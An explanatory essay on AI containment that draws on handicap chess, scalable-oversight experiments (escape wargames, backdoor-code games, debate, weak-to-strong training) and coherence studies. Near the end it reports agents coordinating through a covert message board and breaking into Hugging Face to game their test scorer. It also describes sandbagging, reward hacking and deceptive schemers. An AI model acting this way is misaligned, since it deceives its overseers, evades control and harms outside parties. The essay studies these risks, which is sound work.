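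In Jerusalem, everyone who won at rook odds, starting a rook ahead of Leela, had an accuracy of at least 97%. Accuracy measures how little a player's moves worsen their position, as judged by a chess engine. Winners of any chess game tend to have high accuracy, so the 97% figure partly reflects the fact that these players won. It is more surprising that people lost with accuracies as high as 90% to 92%. They seldom blundered outright, but Leela kept the position complicated until they overlooked something deep or ran short of time.

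### How much thinking time is worth

Leela plays fast whatever the time limit, so a longer game gives extra thinking time only to the human. Kaufman compared the Jerusalem games with 59 blitz games that Leela played at rook odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50. Leela's performance rating was 2909 in the blitz games and 2321 in Jerusalem, so the extra time helped the humans by nearly 600 points.

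His estimates of how strong a person must be to break even show the same effect. The blitz figures, which readers quoted on LessWrong, are for games with five minutes per player plus three seconds per move. They use ratings from the chess site Lichess, where even Magnus Carlsen, then the world's top-rated player, was rated 3131. The figures for slow games use the international federation's scale, so the columns aren't directly comparable.

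| Leela starts without | Blitz, March 2025 (Lichess rating) | Slow games, December 2025 (international rating) |
|---|---|---|
| A knight | 3200 | about 2600 |
| A rook | 3050 | about 2400 |
| Two knights | no estimate | perhaps 2000 |
| Its queen | 2550 | no estimate |

On these estimates, nobody alive would break even at knight odds in blitz, but a strong grandmaster could in a slow game. A little direct evidence for this comes from *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, a thread on the computer-chess forum TalkChess. A player posting as M ANSARI described good results at slower speeds but constant trouble in one-minute games, where a single error was fatal. Kaufman wrote that top-50 players had played about 180 blitz games at knight odds without winning one, yet the grandmaster Joel Benjamin had won a slow match with two wins, one loss and five draws. That was before a major upgrade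 in February 2025.

A chess programmer complained that blitz proves nothing because people make silly errors at that speed. Kaufman (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, replied that a strong grandmaster with three minutes plays about as well as a 2200 player with half an hour, so we should expect Leela's performance to drop by several hundred points in long games. That seems a reasonable way to treat the blitz results. They are informative about hurried overseers, such as staff trying to follow an AI agent that their laboratory has chosen to let act at full speed.

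The large online record also calls for caution. By December 2025 Leela's handicap bots had played more than a million games on Lichess, mostly against anonymous volunteers. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* charts many of these games by handicap and by the human's rating, and its author suspects that the results overstate Leela's strength. Players who start winning get bored and stop, or move on to a smaller advantage, while those who keep losing carry on. Players also copy Leela's fast pace and so play worse than usual. A reader added that they resign early because the games are unrated and a rematch is always available. The author guesses that all this inflates Leela's apparent strength by a couple of hundred points. The prize matches avoid most of these problems but involve far fewer people.

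### What each side gets right

Miles's claim fails as a general rule. People with an extra rook won five of the games in Jerusalem, and Xiong won his match against an engine that no human could beat on equal terms. People who stress the advantages of owning the hardware and the off switch are right that the side with a big enough lead wins.

But they would have struggled to say how big. Queen odds looked like a safe margin after titotal, rated 1600 on Lichess for games of moderate length, won nine out of ten games there. By late 2024, the Leela Chess Zero project estimated Leela's rating at queen odds at between 2000 and 2700, depending on the time limit. Even at the bottom of that range, the Elo formula gives a 1600 player an expected score of only about 9%.

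A different way of training and a better model of the opponent were enough to produce these results, without a program that was better at ordinary chess. In containment, a safety margin measured against one AI may likewise disappear when the next one is much better at predicting its guards, even if it is no more capable in general. A laboratory would be repeating the Stockfish experiment if it tested its safeguards with an AI that did not try to exploit the staff's mistakes.

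The chess record also doesn't show how much intelligence makes up for a given lack of resources, because a piece's value depends on the player's skill, how long the player has to think, and how soon the piece can join the game. Kaufman now counts a missing rook as about 4 points in the starting position, rather than the traditional 5, which fits both Nakamura's disappointment and the amateur's 50 games.

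### Where chess stops resembling the world

One LessWrong reader thought the original experiment gave "essentially zero information" about AI, because the handicap that matters in chess has no known equivalent elsewhere. Another replied that he would have become more worried if Stockfish had kept winning no matter what it gave up. If that result would have worried him more, the actual result should reassure him slightly. Both have a point, and how much the results should change our view of AI depends on which features of chess produced them.

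Chess has fixed rules, and the players take turns and see the whole board. Both know from the first move that they are playing and who the opponent is. Several of these features help the side with more material. The real world has secret information, new technology and possible betrayal, and titotal accepts that all three favour the more intelligent party. An AI that thinks much faster than people could also act many times before they respond, whereas in chess it has to wait for their move.

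The biggest difference may be that a chess player can't decline to start. As readers pointed out under both versions of the post, a clever agent with few resources would do better to cooperate, find allies, hide its intentions and build up its strength than to begin an open fight. A scenario with all the world's armies against one AI in one data centre assumes that somebody has caught the AI early. Catching it early is itself a contest of wits, which the experiments with missing pieces don't test.

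Other differences favour people. Their lead could be far greater than a queen, since an AI caught early would depend on them for electricity and computers. As titotal says, it is hard to outthink a missile. People can also change the rules, which a losing chess player cannot do. Germany forged British banknotes on a huge scale in the Second World War, and one LessWrong reader took this to show how easily a determined enemy could bring down a modern economy. Another replied that the British government could have issued a more secure note and used tax and bank records to restore people's fortunes. Chance matters too, because a single contest full of unpredictable events may be too short for superior skill to show.

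Even a perfect analogy would only help answer whether an AI could escape if it tried. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* predicts that attempts to control AI will fail, but for other reasons, such as the work of telling good AI research from research that only looks good. On escape, it mostly agrees with people who are more hopeful about control. It argues that the games are more useful to newcomers who assume that structural advantages nearly always win, and who can try playing with an extra rook or queen themselves.

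The scoring also differs, because people who want to contain an AI don't have to defeat it, and a draw would be a complete success. In Jerusalem the players with an extra rook scored only 29%, but they avoided losing in 13 of 31 games, or 42%. Competitors in the queen-for-knight challenge found draws fairly easy, because Leela would usually repeat moves when it was far behind. However, a draw ends a chess game, while a contained AI can try again the next day. If people had a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, and the attempts were independent, they would have about an even chance of stopping 70 in a row.

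## Measuring how well weak overseers check strong systems

Whether people could stop 99% of an AI's attempts to escape depends on how well they can check a system that is better than they are at the task. The intuition that checking is easier than doing conflicts with the intuition that nobody can supervise what they do not understand. Researchers have begun to test both by having weak overseers check stronger AI models and counting how often the overseers are right.

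### Is checking easier than doing?

Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei notes that a Sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid quickly. Similarly, a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but anyone can soon see whether it works. The alignment researcher Jan Leike applies this idea to supervision in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program, but if an AI points to a possible bug, deciding whether it is real is much easier than finding it.

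The website example also shows the limits of the idea, because a visitor can see that the pages load but not whether the site leaks passwords. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the same worry on a larger scale. If models come to write millions of lines of code that people can't understand, it could be very difficult to tell whether the models are acting as intended.

*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* traces the optimistic intuition that checking is easier than generating to the study of NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Checking is probably easier than solving within that class, but that doesn't show it is easier for problems outside it. For example, anyone can write a program that halts, but no general method can determine whether any given program will halt. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice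 for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) concludes that whether checking is easier than generating depends on the task.

The dispute matters because people could safely hand over almost any work if they could easily check the results. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth guesses that he and Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of AI debate, disagree mainly about whether checking is that easy. Christiano's view may be narrower than Wentworth's account of it, but the question would divide many other people too.

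Measurements give some support to both sides. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to hard maths problems step by step. On all but a few problems, the models judged a larger share of steps accurately than they had written correctly. This is weaker support than it sounds, because a model that approved every step would get the same score on both measures. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), AI checkers usually recognised correct answers whichever model had written them, but they rejected far fewer wrong answers when the writer was a stronger model. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors, and strong models do so less. An overseer's record against weak systems therefore probably overstates how well it would check strong ones.

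### Building a gap on purpose

Nobody can yet test an overseer on a superintelligence, so experimenters put the overseer at a disadvantage. Some withhold knowledge by letting two AIs read a story that the overseer can't see or by asking laypeople about surgery. Some give the overseer less time to think, which for an AI can mean switching off its written reasoning. Many use a weaker model as the overseer.

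The experimenter has to know the right answers in every case to score the overseer. The tests therefore cover tasks that somebody can already check by other means, although supervision matters most when no such check exists.

### Oversight as a game with ratings

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, made the most systematic attempt to measure how oversight changes with the capability gap between overseer and system. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, who tries to keep control, and a Houdini, who tries to defeat the Guard. They had models play both parts against each other and gave each model a separate Elo rating for each part. They compared these ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

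They expected the relation to have three straight pieces. With g for general ability and E for the rating in the game:

- E = E₁ when g is below g₁, because the model is too weak to play the game at all
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂
- E = E₂ when g is above g₂, because there is nothing left to learn

The slope α is the number of points a model gains in the game for each extra point of general ability.

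They first tried this on a small counting game, in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always win. Models wrote programs to play the game, and the ratings roughly followed the predicted shape, with a second plateau once models had found the winning strategy.

Engels and colleagues then turned to four games that resemble oversight more closely. They estimated how often a Guard would succeed if the strongest Houdini were 400 points above it in general ability:

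| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Guard's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two AIs is defending the right answer | Judges improve, debaters hardly change | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy among them | Both sides improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw that another AI put into a program | Attackers improve a lot, Guards only slightly | 10.0% |
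| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Guards improve, the escaping AI hardly changes | 9.4% |

### Why the choice of game matters so much

In Debate, a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, and on this estimate the judge's skill adds less than two percentage points. A player acting at random would almost never win the other three games, which helps explain why Debate looks far safer than they do.

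In the wargames, stronger AIs escaped about as often as weaker ones, so the 9.4% must mostly reflect how hard the game is for a Guard, regardless of the capability gap. Another AI narrated each game and decided at the end whether there had been an escape, so the result also depends partly on what that narrator judged plausible.

Stronger attackers did better on the backdoor task because they more often produced a flaw that worked. Guards were no more likely to miss a working flaw from a stronger attacker than one from a weaker attacker. This is less worrying than a steady improvement in deception would be, but the pattern may not last once every attacker can write a working flaw.

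Engels and colleagues recommend choosing methods of oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from extra ability than its opponent does. This is sensible advice for designing a single check, but an AI trying to defeat its overseers could look for the check it is most likely to beat. A company with an excellent debate procedure would therefore still depend on how well it audits code.

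### Letting each trusted model check the next

The success rates in the table already assume the best use of nested oversight. In this scheme, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the overall probability of success is the product of the steps' probabilities.

Suppose the final Houdini is 800 points above the first Guard, and each point of general ability is worth one point in the game to either side. Suppose also that the game favours the Guard by 400 points when the players are equally able. With a single step, the Houdini is 400 points ahead in the game, and the Guard wins 9% of the time. With two steps of 400 points, the Guard's advantage cancels the gap at each step, so each Guard wins half the time and both win 25% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each Guard wins 76%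 of the time, and all four win 33% of the time. With eight steps, the chance that every Guard wins falls to 27%, because there are more chances to fail.

Without the Guard's initial advantage, nesting lowers the chance of success. One step across an 800-point gap succeeds 1% of the time, while two steps of 400 points both succeed 0.8% of the time. So nested oversight can help only if the overseer already has an advantage. Even in the favourable example, the best plan fails two times out of three.

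The scheme also assumes that a model that passes its check can be trusted as the next overseer, but beating a model at Mafia doesn't show that it is trustworthy.

### What the 400-point figures assume

The models that Engels and colleagues tested had general ratings from 1103 to 1377, a range of only 274 points, so every figure for a 400-point gap comes from extending the fitted lines. In the backdoor game, even the strongest attackers barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest Guards, far below the 90% projected for a 400-point gap.

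The projection assumes that neither side reaches the upper plateau, although the plateau is part of the paper's own theory. It also assumes that a mistake at one step of nested oversight doesn't make a mistake at the next more likely, but two models with similar training might well share a blind spot. The debate results further assume that the debaters oppose each other instead of cooperating to deceive the judge.

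Engels and colleagues acknowledge most of this and call their work a small first step. They hope that more realistic games will eventually let researchers estimate the probability that people lose control of a superintelligence. The present games can't provide that estimate, but they show that oversight has no single success rate at a given gap in intelligence.

### Debate, from 2022 to 2026

In theory, debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, and experiments can test whether this holds for real judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews the results up to 2024 and describes them as mixed. In 2022, short debates about long stories didn't help judges. Julian Michael and colleagues in 2023, and Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, had more success when the debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't. The advantage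 shrank when the judge could read it too, which suggests that some of the gain came from supplying missing evidence rather than from better checking. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the improvement described in its title.

The usual comparison also gave debate an advantage. In "consultancy", a single AI argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that debate beat consultancy in experiments that assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always trusted the consultant would do no better than chance.

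Elasky and colleagues removed that handicap by letting each AI argue for its own assessment. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another could criticise it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings, adding the critic raised the judge's score by about 14 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. The critic made no difference in the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the criticism instead of summarising it. Nearly all the benefit came from a single critique.

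In a later summary, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues extended the finding to maths and reported that judges below a minimum level of ability didn't benefit. This threshold resembles the lower plateau in Engels and colleagues' curve. The result partly supports both intuitions, since a weak judge can check work it couldn't produce, but only if it understands enough to follow the criticism.

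Debate may be more useful in training than as a one-off check. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems with a weaker model as the judge, whose verdicts were the only reward. Without a critic, the rewards kept rising while the answers got worse, because the model was learning to satisfy the judge. With a critic trained alongside the model, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Preventing the decline after the peak matters more, since developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

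Without a word limit, however, the critic won on almost every problem, including many that the other model must have solved correctly. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what the players can do.

### When the judges are people

People often come to a debate with false beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics. They arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the share who chose the correct statement from a pair from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser made no significant difference.

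That is good evidence that debate can correct mistakes, but the final accuracy of 57.6% is low. With roughly 90 people in that condition, it isn't clearly better than tossing a coin. Combining several people's votes, giving more weight to confident voters, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate didn't consistently help AI judges. When Carro and colleagues gave the judges no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Companies that want to replace human judges with cheaper models can't assume that a method that helps people will also help those models.

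In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied a more ordinary situation, in which people know that an AI is usually right. They gave each of 192 people four questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The AI's initial answer was right on three of the four. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they talked to the AI, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting its initial answer.

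Overall accuracy is a poor measure of oversight, though, because someone who always defers to the AI scores 75% and never catches a mistake. People in this experiment correctly answered 72 (38%) of the 192 questions that the AI had initially got wrong. In 20 of those cases, the AI supported the right answer during the conversation. Showing people arguments for both answers helped them when the AI was wrong, but did not significantly improve overall accuracy.

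More time and effort didn't solve the problem in a second experiment, in which Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to research 48 questions online, for about 20 minutes each. Those who also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up were right 73% of the time, and the others 74%. Both groups became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

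Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. On factual questions, people who talked to the AI for longer did worse. The teams' success could be partly due to people answering the questions they knew and deferring to the AI on the rest. That strategy doesn't require them to judge the AI's reasoning, and it will help less as models come to know everything their overseers know.

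### Training a strong model on a weak one's labels

Weak-to-strong training tests whether a capable model can learn more from a weak teacher than the teacher knows. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023. A weak model labels examples, a stronger model trains on those labels, and researchers calculate how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score after training on true labels − teacher's score)

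If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70%, and a student trained on true labels 80%, the gap recovered is 0.5. Students often beat their teachers, but *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that they still do worse than models trained on true labels, and that recent theory attributes this partly to systematic mistakes they inherit from the teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image classifiers on 19 kinds of degraded picture, and the student did worse than its teacher on 11 of them.

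In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning existing methods on a set of chat preferences and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, acting as researchers, then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 0.97. The copies' best method also recovered 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

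The AI researchers could submit unlimited attempts to a server that held the true labels. People supervising a system beyond human ability would have no such server, so they would have to hope that a method tuned on easier problems would also work on harder ones. The AI researchers also gamed the score in some entries, which people had to find and disqualify.

### Beyond the measured range

Curves like those of Engels and colleagues can show how an overseer's success changes across the capability gaps that researchers can build. These curves are directly useful if companies use each generation of models to oversee the next, which Kenton and colleagues consider a realistic path, because the gap between neighbouring generations might stay within the measured range.

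The curves are much less informative about a person overseeing a superintelligence. If overseers stop improving before the systems they check do, success will fall faster than the fitted lines predict. If the systems stop improving first, oversight will get easier. Measurements taken at lower capability levels can't show where either side will stop improving. Unlike the Guards in these games, people also won't be much more capable in the next generation.

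The curves also don't show how well a strong system could do if it were trained for the contest. Engels and colleagues' Houdinis were ordinary models following a prompt, and a model trained for the role might do much better, as Leela did when it was trained for handicap chess.

A system playing Houdini could also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. Researchers would then record a reassuring curve and couldn't tell it from one that reflected real weakness. Kenton and colleagues tried a mild version of this problem by instructing a model to give wrong answers. The rewards for convincing the judge soon overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. An instruction in a prompt is probably much easier to train away than an aim the model has learned, and they left learned aims for future work.

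## Whether smarter systems pursue goals more coherently

To fail a test on purpose, or plan for months around its overseers, an AI needs a goal that stays much the same over time. Many arguments that advanced AI can't be controlled assume a very intelligent system would have such a goal, as do the theorems about agents that maximise a reward. Humans give some reason to doubt this, since they are the most intelligent creatures known, yet they break resolutions, change their minds and undermine their own plans.

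The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned the assumption that a superintelligence will also be "supercoherent", meaning more consistent in pursuing its goals than any person or human institution. He suspected that smarter agents tend to be less coherent, or more of a "hot mess". If he is right, the failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like a takeover. He also expected these failures to be less surprising, because incoherence would be obvious at every stage of development, whereas a coherent AI with slightly wrong aims might cooperate until those aims required it to stop.

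### A survey of 60 entities

There was no accepted measure of coherence, so Sohl-Dickstein asked people for their judgments. He recruited 14 acquaintances who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them drew up lists of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and organisations, one list each, for a total of 60 entities. Five people, one of whom had also drawn up a list, then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He didn't tell them his hypothesis, and nobody ranked by both qualities, so no rater could create a link between the two rankings.

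The people ranking intelligence had to consider each entity's capability and ignore how well the entity used it. Those ranking coherence had to consider whether the entity seemed to optimise a single fixed goal, whether its behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far it was "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

Raters judged smarter entities to be less coherent, whether they were living creatures, organisations or AI models. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub Kraus describes the correlation as strong for creatures and AI models and moderate for organisations.

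Sohl-Dickstein presented this as a pilot study. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. In the LessWrong discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one reader found that only two of the five intelligence raters had ranked the language model GPT-3 above an oak tree, and thought that the results for humans alone gave the hypothesis little support. Another suspected that the result for organisations came from how people choose examples. An organisation can become well known by being clever or by being single-minded, so the two qualities may look opposed among well-known organisations even if they are unrelated in general.

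### Simple things look coherent

The main objection to Sohl-Dickstein's survey is that observers have few chances to see an entity contradict itself if it does very little. A single goal explains everything a thermostat does, for example. One reader pointed out that a person who runs the heating with the window open looks disorganised, but a thermostat in the same room doesn't, because it can't close windows. Sohl-Dickstein also suggested that people may see incoherence in clever creatures because they don't understand what those creatures are trying to do.

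The raters also had to give one rank for two different qualities, having "a single fixed goal" and being "not self-undermining". Someone who skilfully pursues five unrelated ambitions without undermining any of them would do badly on the first and well on the second.

### A disorderly agent can still do harm

Smarter systems might not be safer even if the raters were right. The raters put the US Congress near the bottom for coherence, but Kraus thinks a Congress that could achieve almost anything it wanted would still pursue useful means such as resources, so instrumental convergence needs an agent to be somewhat coherent but not supercoherent. Another reader observed that people kill vast numbers of amoebas with bleach without having any consistent policy towards them.

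Sohl-Dickstein allowed for this by suggesting that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it has an effective capability of 8, while one with a capability of 100 that applies only 30% has 30, so the less coherent agent is nearly four times as effective. The survey produced only rankings, so it can't show whether coherence falls fast enough to cancel the growth in capability. Developers are also trying to prevent any such fall, because customers value a model less if it can't stick to a task.

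### Counting errors instead of opinions

In a footnote to the 2023 post, Sohl-Dickstein proposed restating his hypothesis in terms of bias and variance, two standard components of statistical error. In January 2026 he and four colleagues published measurements based on this idea. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave AI models the same task many times and checked whether the errors repeated:

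error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is how widely separate attempts scatter around that average. An earlier abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* called the ratio simply "incoherence".

Suppose three models each attempt a coding task 20 times, and four automatic tests check every attempt. Model A always passes the same three tests and always fails the fourth. Model B passes each test in 15 of its 20 attempts, and model C passes each test in 19 of 20. A pass counts as 1, a failure as 0, and the target is 1 on every test.

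| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 75% |
| C | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 95% |

Model B averages 0.75 on each test, 0.25 short of the target. Its squared bias is therefore 0.25² = 0.0625, and the rest of its error is variance. Model A fails just as often as B, but its failures are entirely predictable, while B's are mostly unpredictable.

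Model C fails much less than B but scores as more incoherent because of how the score is calculated. If a model passes a test in a share p of its attempts, its error on that test is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is p. A model that improved equally on every test would therefore get a higher incoherence score.

### Longer work, more scattered errors

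Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all available by the summer of 2025. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions, real software bugs, and questions about a model's attitude to things like being switched off. They usually collected at least 30 attempts at each. On one question about being disconnected, which they picked as an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt.

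Their most robust finding is that error-incoherence rises with the length of the work. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned for longer and on tasks where they took more actions. A mistake that a model makes every time counts as bias, so this result doesn't follow simply from harder tasks producing more mistakes, as one reader suggested. The models were also less accurate on the questions that took longer, which by itself would tend to lower variance's share of the error, as the formula for p shows.

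To separate length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was about the same. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that this may reflect the questions rather than the models, because a long chain of plausible reasoning can probably justify more of the available answers than a short one can. If so, the correlation would still hold, but it would be a weaker basis for predicting how models behave on other kinds of long task.

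Averaging several attempts makes errors more consistent because the variance falls in inverse proportion to the number of attempts. An average of 32 answers has about 1/32 of the variance of a single answer. This works for exam questions but rarely for an agent acting in the world, because some actions, such as deleting a database, can't be undone and repeated.

### Mixed results on model size

The survey had suggested that smarter systems are less coherent, but the measurements are inconclusive. When Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on general knowledge, the larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. RobertM (2026), a LessWrong writer, points out in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that for Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on four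 of the five groups of questions.

The clearest support for the hot mess theory came from an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance. They interpret this as learning the right objective sooner than learning to pursue it reliably. RobertM objects that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability. The objection is a good one because a network that gets stuck partway isn't pursuing a different goal, so its bias is a poor model of a wrong aim.

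The paper's abstract emphasises the settings in which larger models were more incoherent. In a blog post they revised after the criticism, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, which fits the results better than the abstract's emphasis does.

### A share of error is not an amount of danger

RobertM mainly objects to the definition of error-incoherence. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of more than 99.9%, even though it rarely makes mistakes. That score is no reason to believe the model won't pursue goals contrary to people's interests. A rock would count as extremely coherent under the same definition, because it always does the same thing.

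Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a model would still be a much better one to have. When it went wrong, its errors would be unlikely to point the same way across different copies or over time, unless its developers had trained it towards a bad goal. (He added that the score for a rock is undefined until somebody gives the rock a task.)

The reply is somewhat persuasive when applied to containment. If an escape takes ten wrong steps in a row, an AI that makes each one by accident 5% of the time, independently, would complete all ten about once in ten trillion tries. An AI that was trying to escape would take them on purpose.

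However, the study compared separate attempts and didn't measure whether errors within one attempt are related. One of its authors acknowledged this in the discussion under RobertM's post and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) describes how a single early mistake can spread, as when a system fetched the wrong profile, applied its risk rules to it and produced an entirely consistent but wrong result. An AI that competently pursued a different bad goal in each run would also score as highly incoherent. David Johnston, who defended the paper in the same discussion, doubts that such an AI would be stable, because whatever made it change goals between runs would probably also make it lose track of them during a run.

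### Deliberate deception and badly chosen goals

RobertM also says that the paper "basically assumes away the possibility of deceptive schemers", AIs that behave well while being measured and pursue a hidden aim later. Sohl-Dickstein answers that such an AI would consistently achieve an outcome that people don't want, so its failures would count as bias.

He is right about the definition, but an experiment can detect that bias only if it includes a situation where the AI would act on its hidden aim. An AI that answered science questions honestly while waiting for a better opportunity would make only ordinary mistakes, which might be almost all variance.

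Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that goals developers instil by mistake are a separate gap. They believe the training objective in their tasks was close to what people intended. They worry that where the two differ, the mismatch will come to account for most of the error as models improve and other errors shrink. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* interprets a 2026 break-in by AI agents similarly, as agents trying to succeed at a task by means nobody intended.

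The results may still be weak evidence about superintelligence. Johnston argues that if AI systems became generally competent before they acquired the right aims, they should fail consistently, as the CoinRun agent did when it kept running to the end of the level. Scattered failures therefore count somewhat against that theory, but he calls them "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be confused rather than scheming. Sohl-Dickstein gives them more weight because trends measured in small AI systems have often continued in large ones, and he trusts such trends more than thought experiments.

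### Agreeing on a definition first

The 2023 survey relied on six people's interpretations of a description of coherence, and their disagreement suggests that those interpretations differed. The 2026 study instead used a measurement that anyone can reproduce, whether errors repeat, but this is only part of what people mean when they predict that a superintelligence will pursue its goals relentlessly.

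Other definitions of coherence give different trends. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested whether language models' preferences between outcomes run in circles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Such cycles became rarer as models grew, and their probability was below 1% for the largest, so larger models are more coherent by this definition. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) cites later work that found substantial incoherence even in capable models, although reasoning reduced it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), which used only three scenarios, found that no model consistently followed a coherent policy in its moral verdicts. These findings are compatible, because a model can have orderly preferences and still make scattered mistakes when it acts.

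The kind of coherence that matters for control is whether an AI keeps working towards an outcome that people are trying to prevent. An experimenter could give a model the opportunity to pursue such an outcome, interrupt it repeatedly, and record how often it resumed pursuing it. The result would be much harder to dismiss if people who expect AI to pursue goals relentlessly and people who expect it to act incoherently had agreed beforehand that this was what they meant by coherence.

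## What real failures of containment show

Something close to that experiment happened by accident in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was running AI agents on cybersecurity tasks and meant each one to work alone, but some had gained control of an internal system and were leaving each other messages there. After heavy traffic from the agents caused an outage on 4 July, the company paused several tests, worked on fixing the weakness and switched to a fresh copy of the system, which erased the messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July. Within about a day, newly launched agents were exchanging messages again, and by 11 July hundreds of them were breaking into another company's systems.

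### The break-in at Hugging Face

The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the attack from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

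OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the new message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack, which reached private databases and repositories. Roughly 95% of these agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was testing without its usual cybersecurity filters.

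The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored. An estimated 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way, and agents stuck with one looked for ways to cheat. They worked out the expected answers within hours, but believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained them. In fact, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting those answers. Their written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was out of bounds and unethical.

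The attack partly fits instrumental convergence, since agents pursuing a good score sought access and information. It fits the prediction of self-preservation less well, because some agents ended their own runs, or risked ruining them, so that others could learn about the scorer. Hundreds of agents also pushed in the same direction for days, which looks nothing like a set of unrelated errors.

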